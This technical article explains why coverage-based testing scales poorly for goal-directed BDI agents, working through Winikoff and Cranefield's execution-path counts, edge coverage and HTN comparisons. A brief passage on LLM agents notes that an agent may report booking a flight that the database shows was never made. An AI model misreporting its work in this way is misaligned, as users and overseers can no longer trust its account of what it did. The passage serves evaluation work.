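# Goal-directed agents and the limits of coverage-based testing

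## Goal-directed agents, execution paths and coverage criteria

In coverage-based testing, testers judge a set of software tests by how much of the program it exercises. They pick a rule, such as that every line of code must run at least once, measure how far the existing tests satisfy it, and write more tests until they do. The method suits programs that take a predictable route from input to output. A goal-directed agent's route is less predictable because its programmer supplies goals and several ways of reaching each one, and the agent chooses among them while it runs and switches to another when its first choice fails. Every choice and every possible failure adds routes through the program, usually far more than a tester could try.

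Engineers who deployed such systems noticed the difficulty early. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, quote a 2006 report that agents "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations". They set out to replace that impression with a calculation of how large a test suite must be to count as adequate for an agent. Both the required size and what an adequate suite tells a tester about the agent depend on how the agent runs and on the rule used to define adequacy.

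### How a BDI agent runs

The calculation concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which Winikoff and Cranefield chose because many platforms run them using the same well-defined procedure. The name goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that practical reasoning involves deciding what to bring about and then deciding how, usually by adopting a ready-made plan. *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) describes beliefs as the agent's stored information about its surroundings, desires (or goals) as states of affairs to achieve, and intentions as commitments to particular goals, which the program holds as stacks of plans in progress.

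The recipes sit in a plan library that a programmer writes in advance. Each plan has three parts: the event it responds to, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body, which is a sequence of steps. A step is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a subgoal. Most platforms treat a new goal as one more event, so a single cycle handles everything:

1. An event arrives, from outside or from a plan that is already running.
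2. The interpreter (the program that executes the agent's plans) looks up every plan whose event pattern matches. These are the relevant plans.
3. It checks the conditions of the relevant plans against the agent's current beliefs. Those whose conditions hold are the applicable plans. If there are none, the goal fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
4. It selects one applicable plan and runs the body step by step. A subgoal in the body starts the same cycle one level down.
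5. If a step fails, the whole plan fails and failure handling begins. In the commonest scheme the interpreter returns to step 3, leaves out the plans it has already tried, and picks another. The goal fails only when no untried applicable plan remains.

If a plan's condition contains variables, the plan can have several applicable instances. For example, a plan for catching a bus from any nearby stop has two instances if the agent knows of two nearby stops.

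Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate the cycle with an agent whose goal is to go home. Its library holds three plans:

| Plan | Condition | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (train) | A train is imminent | Walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| B (bicycle) | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C (bus) | None: always applicable | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

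An earlier version of the paper, Winikoff and Cranefield (2008), includes the code for plan A in JACK, a BDI language built on Java. The condition is a single line that compares the time until the next train with an acceptable wait. The check at the station is a function call, and the plan fails if the call returns false.

These few lines can produce several different runs. If a train is imminent and on time, the agent walks to the station, rides the train and walks home. If the agent reaches the station and finds the trains delayed, the second step of plan A fails and the interpreter looks for alternatives, which leaves only the bus if it is raining. In a third run, no train is imminent and it is raining, so the agent tries the bus first, but this fails because of a strike. If the rain has stopped by then, plan B has become applicable and the agent can cycle.

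That third run requires the platform's interpreter to check the conditions again after the failure. De Silva and colleagues report that some languages, including JACK, can check conditions early and store the list of applicable plans. An agent that made its list in the rain would not find the bicycle on it, and would give up. Platforms also differ in whether the interpreter or the programmer handles recovery. In JACK and several other languages, the interpreter tries the alternatives itself, and when they run out it backtracks to the parent goal and looks for another plan there. Jason, another BDI platform, posts a failure event and leaves the programmer to write the plan that handles it, although it also provides a ready-made pattern for the usual retrying. The languages 2APL and 3APL let programmers write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield's results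 apply to the platforms that retry, and their analysis excludes these rules because they can do almost anything and no general count could allow for them.

A BDI agent backtracks after it has already acted, whereas a planning program searches for a plan before anyone acts on it and can discard any option that leads to a dead end. If the agent has walked to the station when its plan fails, for example, its next plan starts from the station.

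### Goal-plan trees and execution paths

A goal-plan tree describes the same program statically. In the example, the root is the goal "go home", and its three branches are plans A, B and C. Plans A and C each have four steps below them, and plan B has one. The tree alternates between "or" (a goal needs only one of its plans) and "and" (a plan needs all of its steps). It gets deeper when a step is itself a subgoal with its own plans. For example, the programmer could make "catch the train" a subgoal, with one plan for buying a ticket from a machine and another for using a travel card.

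Running the agent turns this tree into a sequence of actions, each marked as a success or a failure. A complete sequence is an execution path. For example, "walk to the station, check the train (fails), walk to the bus stop, check the buses, catch one, walk home" is a path. If "catch one" fails and the agent then rides a bicycle, that is a different path. The agent's behaviour space is the set of all its paths. Winikoff and Cranefield count a path for every order in which the agent might try the plans, because changing circumstances can make different plans applicable at different moments. They model the possibility that an action fails, but not the reason.

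A path can end in success or failure, but neither result establishes whether the agent behaved correctly. An agent succeeds when it achieves its goal, whereas correct behaviour must conform to a specification, which the goal-plan tree does not contain. Winikoff and Cranefield describe a traffic-control agent that achieves a goal by turning every signal at an intersection green, which is successful but wrong. They also describe an agent that tries to route cars from one point to another when an accident has blocked a key bridge between them. In that case, the agent should fail. A tester therefore cannot judge a test by whether the agent reports success. Someone has to decide what the agent should have done on each path, and a large behaviour space also increases that work.

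### Agents built on language models

Most software now called an "agent" is an LLM agent, which has no BDI-style plan library and instead uses a large language model to choose the next action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common short definition of an LLM agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". It consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and its behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training, not written by hand. The harness is ordinary written code that sends the model instructions and descriptions of the available tools, carries out the tool calls the model requests, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model can express an intent to call a tool, but only the harness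 can execute the call. The harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines, according to *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* by Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026). They single out the part of the harness that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call and looks up the matching function. A coverage tool can count lines and branches in all of this code, but the model's choice of what to do next is not among those branches, because no programmer wrote it as one.

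Success and correctness can differ for these agents too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The guide also describes a flight-booking benchmark task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, gave the user a better solution, so the fault was in the specification.

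### Coverage criteria

To measure how much of a program a test exercises, testers represent the program as a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run in sequence, and each edge is a possible transfer of control from one block to another. A test runs the program on a chosen input, tracing one path through the graph from start to end, and compares the result with the expected one. An action in a BDI program can fail, so the graph also needs edges for failure. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives every program and sub-program two exits, one for success and one for failure.

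A coverage criterion is a rule about which parts of the graph a test suite must exercise. Testers can use it as a stopping rule, by which a suite is either adequate or not, or as a measurement, by which a suite that meets 85 of 100 requirements has 85% coverage. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys dozens of these rules. The two most relevant to agents are all paths, which requires the suite to include every path from start to end, and all edges, also known as branch coverage, which requires only that each edge appear in at least one test.

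Winikoff and Cranefield explain adequacy with a program that has a single if/else. A concrete version, which prints the absolute value of a whole number, takes four lines:

```
1  read x
2  if x < 0 then y := -x
3           else y := x
4  print y
```

The graph forks at line 2 and joins again at line 4, so there are two paths. A suite with the inputs −3 and 5 covers both paths and every edge. With only one fork, path coverage and edge coverage require the same tests. They differ when the code has two independent if/else statements in sequence, because there are then four paths, but two well-chosen tests still cover every edge.

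One criterion subsumes another if, for every program, any suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. All paths subsumes all edges, since a suite that runs every path also runs every edge. All edges subsumes statement coverage, the rule that every statement must run. Statement coverage does not subsume all edges, because if an "if" has no "else", one test that makes the condition true can run every statement without taking the edge that skips the body of the "if".

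The definition of "subsumes" concerns only how demanding the criteria are, not how many faults they find. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Frankl and Weyuker that a subsuming criterion is not always better at detecting faults, though later work by Zhu identified testing scenarios in which it is. In the four-line program, suppose the programmer had typed "x < 2" by mistake in line 2. The program would then print −1 for the input 1. The suite of −3 and 5 would cover every path through the faulty program and pass, while a single test with the input 1 would cover only half the paths but expose the fault.

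Mutation score tries to measure fault detection more directly. The tester, usually with a tool, plants small artificial faults in the program, one in each copy, and counts how many of these mutants the suite detects. Take three mutants of the program above. The first replaces "−x" with "x" in line 2, and the input −3 reveals it. The second is the "x < 2" mistake, which survives. The third replaces "x < 0" with "x ≤ 0", which changes nothing, because minus zero is zero. No test could ever detect it. Zhu and colleagues leave such equivalent mutants out of the count, so the suite scores one out of two, or 50%, with complete path coverage. Adding the input 1 brings it to 100%. (Xiong and colleagues divide by all the generated mutants, a simpler rule that would give the original suite one out of three.)

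### What an adequate suite shows

In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart sought an adequacy criterion strong enough that any program passing an adequate test suite would contain no errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon found no computable criterion could meet this requirement and turned to practical approximations. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria*, compare these approximations to building codes. A buyer might well avoid a house that violates the code, but wouldn't buy one just because it complies. Similarly, if no test runs a statement, the suite cannot reveal a fault in it, and the tester knows exactly what is missing. If the suite meets the criterion, the tester has some evidence of thoroughness but no guarantee. Even covering all paths leaves much unexamined because it ignores the values of variables. For example, a program that only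 squares a number has one path but performs a different computation for each number.

The number of tests a criterion requires is easier to determine than the criterion's value. Winikoff defines the testability of a program as the smallest number of tests that would satisfy the criterion, and a program is hard to test if even the smallest adequate suite is too large to run. This number depends on which criterion the tester adopts. Winikoff calls all edges an optimistic choice, and cites a textbook that describes it as the "generally accepted minimum". Zhu and colleagues consider all paths, at the other extreme, too strong for most programs, because a loop can repeat any number of times and so creates infinitely many paths. Testers avoid this problem by limiting the repetitions, for instance to none or one.

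Winikoff and Cranefield nevertheless adopt all paths as their criterion. The basic goal-plan trees they analyse have no loops, so the number of paths is finite. Their main reason is that an agent's history affects what its plans do. A plan that works as the agent's first move may not work after another plan has failed halfway. For example, a test in which the go-home agent cycles home from the office gives no evidence about the run in which it first walks to the bus stop, learns of the strike and then turns to plan B. The belief "have bicycle" may still be true in that run, but the bicycle is back at the office. If each history needs its own test, an adequate suite needs as many tests as there are paths, and Winikoff and Cranefield use that number as their measure of how hard an agent is to test.

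## How many execution paths a goal-plan tree has

The number of execution paths depends on the shape of the goal-plan tree and on what the agent does when a plan fails. To separate these influences, Winikoff and Cranefield count the paths through the same tree in three cases. In the first, actions always succeed, so the paths differ only in the plans the agent chooses. In the second, actions can fail, and the first failure ends the run. In the third, the agent handles a failure by trying another plan. Failure handling affects the number of paths much more than they had expected.

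### Describing a tree with four numbers

The calculation uses four numbers:

- *j* is the number of applicable plans that each goal has.
- *k* is the number of subgoals in each plan, except for the plans at the bottom of the tree, which have none.
- *d* is the depth, meaning the number of layers of goals.
- *ℓ* is the number of actions before a plan's first subgoal, between each subgoal and the next, and after the last one. A plan at the bottom consists of ℓ actions and nothing else.

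For example, if k = 2 and ℓ = 1, a plan above the bottom layer runs an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and a final action. Here j is the number of applicable plan instances, so one plan in the library can count more than once.

Four numbers can describe a whole tree only if the tree is uniform. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore assume that every goal has the same number of applicable plans, that every plan above the bottom has the same number of subgoals, and that every branch ends at the same depth. All goals in a layer then have the same number of paths, so one calculation covers them. Winikoff and Cranefield call these assumptions "clearly unrealistic", and they later relax some of them and count the paths of an irregular tree from an industrial application.

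They also assume that a goal fails only after the agent has tried all j plans. In practice, a goal can fail sooner, for instance if it is raining and the only untried plan is to cycle. Allowing for this would add failed paths, so the assumption lowers the count.

A small tree is enough to show how the counting works. It has two plans per goal, one subgoal per plan, one action in each position and two layers of goals (j = 2, k = 1, ℓ = 1, d = 2):

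```
GO HOME
  Train plan:  a (walk to station) → GET TICKET → b (ride train)
                 GET TICKET:  e (use machine)  or  f (use phone)
  Bus plan:    c (walk to stop)    → PAY FARE   → d (ride bus)
                 PAY FARE:    g (use cash)     or  h (use card)
```

Winikoff and Cranefield expand a tree of exactly this shape in an appendix, though their actions have only letters.

### When every action succeeds

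An agent can achieve a goal through any one of its plans, so the number of ways to achieve the goal is the sum of the ways to carry out each plan. To carry out a plan, the agent must achieve all of its subgoals, so the number of ways to do that is the product of the ways to achieve each subgoal. In the small tree, the agent can get a ticket in two ways, which gives the train plan two successful paths (a e b and a f b). The bus plan also has two (c g d and c h d), so the agent can get home in four ways.

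For any uniform tree, let S(d) be the number of successful paths for a goal with d layers of goals, including its own. Let b(d) be the number of successful paths for a plan with d layers of goals below it.

```
b(0) = 1
S(d) = j × b(d−1)
b(d) = S(d)^k
```

Substituting one line into another gives S(1) = j, then S(2) = j^(k+1), then S(3) = j^(k²+k+1). The exponent is the number of goals the agent meets in a single run: one at the top, k in the plan it picks there, k² in the layer below, and so on. The agent chooses among j plans for each goal. If j and k are both 2 and the tree has three layers, the agent makes seven choices between two plans, so there are 2⁷ = 128 successful paths.

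### When the first failure ends the run

Now suppose that any action can fail, in one way only, and that the agent then gives up. The train plan in the small tree can fail in five ways (✗ marks the action that failed):

- a✗
- a e✗
- a f✗
- a e b✗
- a f b✗

The bus plan also has five, so the tree has 10 failed paths and, with the four successful ones, 14 in all.

The same reasoning works for longer plans. A plan stops at the first step that fails, and every earlier step must have succeeded. For each possible stopping point, the number of failed paths is the number of ways to get that far multiplied by the number of ways to fail there. Let a(d) be the number of ways a plan can fail, and F(d) the number of ways a goal can:

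```
a(0) = ℓ
a(d) = ℓ + (F(d) + ℓ × S(d)) × (1 + S(d) + ... + S(d)^(k−1))
F(d) = j × a(d−1)
```

The first ℓ in the second line covers the actions before the first subgoal, any of which may fail. In the bracket, F(d) covers a subgoal that fails, and ℓ × S(d) covers a subgoal that succeeds but is followed by an action that fails. The series counts the ways to have completed the earlier subgoals, which can number from 0 to k − 1.

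For the three-layer tree with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the bottom goals have two successful and two failed paths each. The plans one level up can fail in 1 + (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 13 ways, which gives their goals 26 failed paths each. Repeating the calculation for the next level gives 307 ways for a plan to fail and 614 for the top goal. Adding the 128 successful paths gives a total of 742, which is an ordinary size for a test suite.

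### When the agent tries another plan

Failure handling lets a path continue past the point where it would have ended. The smallest case is a goal with two plans of one action each, such as getting a ticket by machine (e) or phone (f). It has six paths:

| Path | Result |
| --- | --- |
| e | Success |
| f | Success |
| e✗ f | Success |
| f✗ e | Success |
| e✗ f✗ | Failure |
| f✗ e✗ | Failure |

The goal therefore has four successful paths and two failed ones. Without failure handling it had two of each.

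These numbers feed into the train plan. It succeeds in four ways, one for each way of getting a ticket. It fails in seven: the walk can fail (one way), both ways of getting a ticket can fail (two ways, because the agent may start with either), or the agent can get a ticket in any of four ways and then miss the train. The bus plan has the same numbers. For the top goal, that gives:

| What happens | Calculation | Paths |
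| --- | --- | --- |
| The first plan succeeds | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| The first plan fails and the other succeeds | 2 × 7 × 4 | 56 |
| Both plans fail | 2 × 7 × 7 | 98 |

With failure handling, the tree has 162 paths (64 successful and 98 failed), compared with 14 without it. Winikoff and Cranefield list all 162. In one path, a e✗ f b✗ c g d, the agent walks to the station, finds the machine broken, buys a ticket by phone, misses the train, walks to the bus stop, pays cash and rides home. Another begins the same way but ends with c✗ because the agent never reaches the bus stop.

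For a goal with j plans, each of which can fail in a ways and succeed in b ways, the general equations are:

```
F = j! × a^j
S = j×b + j×(j−1)×a×b + ... + j!×a^(j−1)×b
```

A goal fails only if all j plans fail. Each plan contributes a factor of a, and the agent can try the plans in j! orders (j! is j × (j−1) × ... × 1). The terms of S correspond to success on the first attempt, the second, and so on up to the last. The equations for plans do not change, because the interpreter recovers from failures at the goal level and a plan still stops at its first failed step.

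The equations give these results for four trees with ℓ = 1. Winikoff and Cranefield consider the values of j, k and d reasonable and fairly low.

| j, k, d | Goals in tree | Actions in tree | Successes, no failure handling | Failures, no failure handling | Successes, failure handling | Failures, failure handling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
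| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

The tree in the top row is a small program with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. At a thousand tests a second, covering all its paths would take nearly 780 years with failure handling and less than a second without it. Winikoff later calculated that covering only the edges of its control-flow graph takes 141 tests. Without failure handling, the 91-goal tree has about 7.9 million paths, which would take a little over two hours to cover at the same rate. The two largest trees have about 52 billion and 7.6 trillion paths even without failure handling, and would take more than a year and a half and about 240 years, respectively.

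Failure handling makes a goal much less likely to fail, because the agent can try another plan. The table shows more failed paths with failure handling than without it, but it counts every path equally, regardless of how likely each one is.

### Why failure handling adds so many paths

Winikoff and Cranefield, in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, refer to "the enormous difference made by failure handling". The difference comes from a change in the equation that counts the ways a goal can fail. If a goal has *j* plans and each can fail in *a* ways, then without failure handling the goal can fail in *j* × *a* ways, because each plan's failures add to the total. With failure handling, it can fail in *j*! × *a*^*j* ways, because the plans can be tried in any order and each way of failing one plan can be followed by every way of failing the next. For two plans that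 can each fail in 100 ways, failure handling raises the number of failed paths from 200 to 20,000.

That alone would not turn 742 paths into trillions. The effect compounds from the bottom of the tree upwards, since the larger counts for a subgoal enter the calculation for the plan above it, which then enter the next goal's. For the tree with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the counts at each depth are:

| Depth of goal | Successes and failures, no failure handling | Successes and failures, failure handling |
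| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 2 | 8 and 26 | 1,024 and 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 and 614 | 6,332,669,231,104 and about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

At depth 1 the two columns barely differ. Below the top goal, each plan can fail in 307 ways without failure handling and in 3,019,651 ways with it. The top goal's equation squares the larger number. As a rough rule, each new layer raises the number of paths to the power k without failure handling, because a run has to get through k subgoals. With failure handling the power is about j × k, because a run may also try all j plans.

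Adding a plan also has a different effect in the two cases. Winikoff and Cranefield derive equations for what happens when a goal with j plans gains one more:

```
F(with j+1 plans) = (j+1) × a × F(with j plans)
S(with j+1 plans) = (j+1) × (b + a × S(with j plans))
```

In the second line, the agent picks one of the j + 1 plans to try first. The plan either succeeds in one of b ways, or fails in one of a ways and the goal then succeeds through the other j plans. Suppose a programmer gives the go-home agent a third plan of the same shape, for a taxi. The number of failed paths rises from 98 to 3 × 7 × 98 = 2,058, and the number of successful ones from 64 to 3 × (4 + 7 × 64) = 1,356. The total rises about 21-fold, from 162 to 3,414. Without failure handling, it would rise from 14 to 21. BDI programming is attractive partly because a programmer can add a plan without changing the existing ones,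 but a tester who wants to cover all paths has to consider how the new plan combines with each of them.

The factor j! is open to an objection. It counts every order in which the agent could try its plans, but in a particular agent many of those orders may never occur. Suppose the interpreter always tries a goal's plans in the order in which the programmer wrote them, and all of them stay applicable. The factors for ordering then drop out of the equations, leaving:

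```
F = a^j
S = b × (1 + a + ... + a^(j−1))
```

Winikoff and Cranefield do not work out this case. For the 21-goal tree, these equations give 12,549,152 successful and 42,003,361 failed paths, or about 54.6 million in total. That is roughly 450,000 times fewer than when the agent can try plans in any order, so the published figures depend heavily on the assumption about ordering. Failure handling still accounts for nearly all of these paths. If the agent always used the first plan for each goal and gave up at the first failure, it would have 14 paths: one in which all 13 actions succeed, and one for each action that could fail.

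### Retrying the same plan

Standard failure handling never repeats a plan for the same goal. A simpler mechanism would post the goal again after each failure and keep no record of the plans already tried. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that this makes the number of paths infinite, even for a goal with two one-action plans, because the agent could keep trying the ticket machine and failing indefinitely. They consider the standard mechanism more appropriate partly for this reason.

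A programmer could also allow repeats but limit the number of attempts. Winikoff and Cranefield do not count paths for such an agent, but their method extends to it easily. Each attempt can use any of the j plans, so it can fail in j × a ways and succeed in j × b ways. With at most m attempts:

```
F = (j×a)^m
S = j×b × (1 + j×a + ... + (j×a)^(m−1))
```

At the top goal of the 162-path tree, j × a is 2 × 7 = 14 and j × b is 2 × 4 = 8. If only the top goal allows repeats, and getting a ticket and paying the fare keep the standard mechanism, the results are:

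| Maximum attempts | Failed paths | Successful paths | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 196 | 120 | 316 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 1,688 | 4,432 |

With two attempts, the total is about twice the 162 paths of the standard mechanism, because the agent may try the train twice or the bus twice. A third attempt multiplies that total by 14. Allowing three attempts at the subgoals as well gives each of them 14 successful and 8 failed paths. The train plan can then fail in 1 + 8 + 14 = 23 ways and succeed in 14. The top goal has 97,336 failed and 60,564 successful paths, although the agent still has only eight different actions.

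### Leaving out paths with many failures

Many of the counted paths require an unlikely series of failures. To get from the first action to the last in the go-home tree, for instance, an agent might have to find the ticket machine broken, miss the train, have its cash refused and then miss the bus. A tester might reasonably ignore such cases, so Winikoff and Cranefield count the paths that remain when they limit the number or share of actions that fail. They say a limit could represent an environment with limited unpredictability, or a programmer with "limited incompetence".

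For a two-layer tree with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1, they could list all 2,946 paths and count the failures in each:

| Failed actions, at most | Successful paths | Failed paths | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 328 | 98 | 426 |
| 3 | 704 | 546 | 1,250 |
| 4 | 960 | 1,282 | 2,242 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,794 | 2,818 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 1,922 | 2,946 |

A path with only one failed action never ends in failure, because the agent always has another plan to try. In this small tree, a tester who ignores paths with more than two failed actions has about 86% fewer paths to cover.

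Larger trees have too many paths to list, so Winikoff and Cranefield use generating functions, which are polynomials that store counts in their coefficients. Each action contributes a factor of x and each failure a factor of y. The successful paths for getting a ticket become 2x + 2x²y, which represents two paths with one action and no failure, and two paths with two actions and one failure. The failed paths become 2x²y². When one step follows another, multiplying their polynomials adds up the actions and failures. The coefficient of x³⁰y² in the final polynomial is then the number of paths with 30 actions of which two failed, and a computer can find this number without generating the paths.

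They applied this to the 91-goal tree, in which j, k and d are all 3, and limited the share of actions in a path that fail:

| Share of actions that fail, at most | Successful paths | Failed paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,594,323 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 0.2 | 6.7 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 0.3 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹⁶ |
| No limit | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

With no failures, only the paths from the first calculation remain. A limit of 0.1 removes all but a minute fraction of the paths, but about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful ones are left. This is partly because a limit on the share of failures still permits many in a long run, such as ten in a path of 100 actions. Failures also lengthen a path, since the agent goes on to another plan, and a long path can vary in more ways than a short one. A limit on the absolute number of failures, such as one or two per run, would reduce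 the count much further, but Winikoff and Cranefield report those figures only for the small tree.

### Recursive plans and parallel subgoals

All the trees so far are finite, but a plan can also post the goal it is meant to achieve. An agent that empties a queue might have one plan that handles an item and then pursues "empty the queue" again, and another that checks that the queue is empty and stops. The tree then refers back to itself and has infinitely many paths, like a program with a loop. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore count only paths up to a maximum number of actions.

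They try a goal with just two plans. One is an action followed by the same goal, and the other is a single action. With a limit of 62 actions, the length of the longest path in the 21-goal tree, this goal has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths and 4.3 × 10⁹ failed ones. The number of failed paths can be checked by hand. The goal fails only if both plans fail, in either order, and the recursive plan can fail at its own action or at the repeated goal inside it. There are therefore 2 failed paths with two actions, 4 with four actions, and so on, doubling with every two actions up to 2³¹ paths with 62 actions. These add up to 2³² − 2, or about 4.3 billion. With a limit of 363 actions, the length of the longest path in the 91-goal tree, there are about 1.9 × 10⁷⁶ successful paths. A program with two actions can have more paths than one with 62 actions if the tester has to allow for long runs.

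Running subgoals in parallel adds more paths. The main calculation assumes that a plan finishes one subgoal before it starts the next. If two subgoals run at the same time and each takes n steps, the agent can interleave them in (2n)! / (n! × n!) ways. That is 70 ways for two subgoals of four steps and 184,756 for two subgoals of ten. The number of interleavings multiplies the number of ways to achieve the subgoals in sequence. Winikoff and Cranefield leave parallel subgoals out of their tables because subgoals are usually sequential and the figures without parallelism are large enough for their argument. They suggest that some interleavings may be equivalent, which would let a tester skip the duplicates, but they do not investigate how many are.

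### Why planning theory does not already answer the question

Researchers in automated planning have long studied hierarchical task networks (HTNs), which are very similar to goal-plan trees. In HTN planning, a program breaks a task into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which involves leaving the house, travelling and getting set up at the office. The agent can leave the house by the stairs or the elevator. Such tasks resemble goals, and the alternative ways of breaking them down resemble plans. Theorists have established how hard many HTN problems are to solve, so one might expect the difficulty of testing BDI agents to follow from their results.

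The HTN results, however, concern other questions. Brand and colleagues analyse whether a given sequence of actions is a valid way to carry out the tasks, whether any executable sequence exists, and whether the agent can reach a given state. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and a complexity result describes how the time or memory needed to find that answer grows with the size of the problem.

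The existence question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every HTN problem. *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) describes restrictions that make it decidable. If each way of breaking down a task contains at most one further task to break down, and that task comes last, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Allowing that task to come either first or last doesn't change the complexity, and neither does dropping the restriction on the initial set of tasks, but doing both makes the problem undecidable.

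For the BDI trees in this analysis, the existence question is trivial. The trees contain only applicable plans and no constraints between actions, so some sequence of actions always achieves the goal. Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate the difference between planning and execution with a goal that has two plans, one consisting of actions a, b and c and the other of d and e. A planner has two options to consider, but an agent that executes the tree can also fail at any of the five actions and switch plans. The equations above give 19 paths for a tester to cover, of which seven succeed (two without a failure, three in which the first plan fails and the second succeeds, and two in which the second fails and the first succeeds) and 12 fail.

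HTN planning comes closer to BDI execution when actions have uncertain outcomes. In *Fully Observable Nondeterministic HTN Planning*, Chen and Bercher (2021) distinguish weak solutions, which work if the outcomes are favourable, from strong ones, which work whatever happens. They still ask whether a solution exists. Their solutions also fix the task breakdown before execution begins, so an unexpected outcome can change only the order of the remaining actions, whereas a BDI agent can switch to a different plan. For most of the problem classes in which the tasks have a fixed order, Chen and Bercher find that uncertain outcomes leave the complexity unchanged. In the 21-goal BDI tree, allowing actions to fail and the agent to recover raises the number of paths from 128 to more than 24 trillion.

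In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) count the solutions to classical planning problems, which have no task hierarchy. A solution is any sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. With a polynomial limit on the length of the sequence, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, while counting solutions is #P-complete, which theorists consider harder. The count covers only sequences that would reach the goal if every action worked, so it leaves out runs that fail or recover. Speck and colleagues translate the planning problem into a logical formula and use software that can count trillions of solutions without listing them. By contrast, counting the paths of a uniform goal-plan tree takes only a few multiplications per layer, because the model has no states or conditions that could rule a path out.

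## How many tests weaker coverage criteria require

Few testers try to cover all paths, even in ordinary programs. *Employment of Multiple Algorithms for Optimal Path-based Test Selection Strategy* (2018) places two criteria, edge pairs and prime paths, between all edges and all paths, and describes all paths as impracticable for most projects. The trillions of tests needed for a 62-action agent might therefore be due to an unreasonable criterion rather than anything special about agents. Winikoff and Cranefield accept that all paths is a strong criterion. They answer the objection partly by counting the paths in ordinary programs of the same size, and suggest studying all edges next as an alternative.

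### Covering every edge

Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, carried out that study on the same four trees, and Winikoff published higher figures a year later:

| Goals | Plans per goal | Actions | All paths | All edges (2016) | All edges (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 2 | 62 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 78 | 141 |
| 91 | 3 | 363 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 | 6,391 |
| 259 | 2 | 776 | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 | 1,585 |
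| 157 | 3 | 627 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 4,767 | 10,777 |

Winikoff expected the all-edges criterion to require fewer tests, but not by such a large margin. He considers test suites of this size feasible, and even the largest would take only about 11 seconds to run at a thousand tests a second.

The numbers are small because one test can cover many edges. For each part P of the program, Winikoff calculates p(P), the smallest number of tests that take every edge in P. He also tracks how many of those tests leave P by the success exit, y(P), and how many leave by the failure exit, n(P). A single action needs two tests, one of each kind. Larger parts follow two main rules:

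```
p(P1 ; P2) = n(P1) + max( y(P1), p(P2) )

p(goal)    = sum over the goal's plans Pi of
             y(Pi) + max( n(Pi), p(goal without Pi) )
```

In a sequence, only tests that succeed in P1 continue into P2, where they can also cover something new. P2 needs additional tests only if too few continue from P1, so the equation takes the larger of two numbers. The path count multiplies them instead, because it combines every successful route through P1 with every route through P2. The rule for goals works the same way, except that the tests that continue are those in which a plan has failed.

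The go-home tree with 162 paths is small enough to work through by hand. Its train plan is a (walk to the station), then e or f (buy a ticket by machine or phone), then b (ride the train). Its bus plan is c (walk to the stop), then g or h (pay by cash or card), then d (ride the bus).

1. Getting a ticket needs six tests, which is all of its paths. Four of them succeed.
2. Riding the train needs only two tests, and four arrive from the ticket goal. The ticket and the ride together therefore need 2 + 4 = 6.
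3. The walk to the station adds one test in which it fails, so the train plan needs seven. It has 11 paths.
4. If the agent tries the train first, one test can end with a successful train ride. Seven more fail somewhere in the train plan and go on to cover the bus plan, which also needs seven. That makes eight.
5. Trying the bus first takes another eight, for a total of 16.

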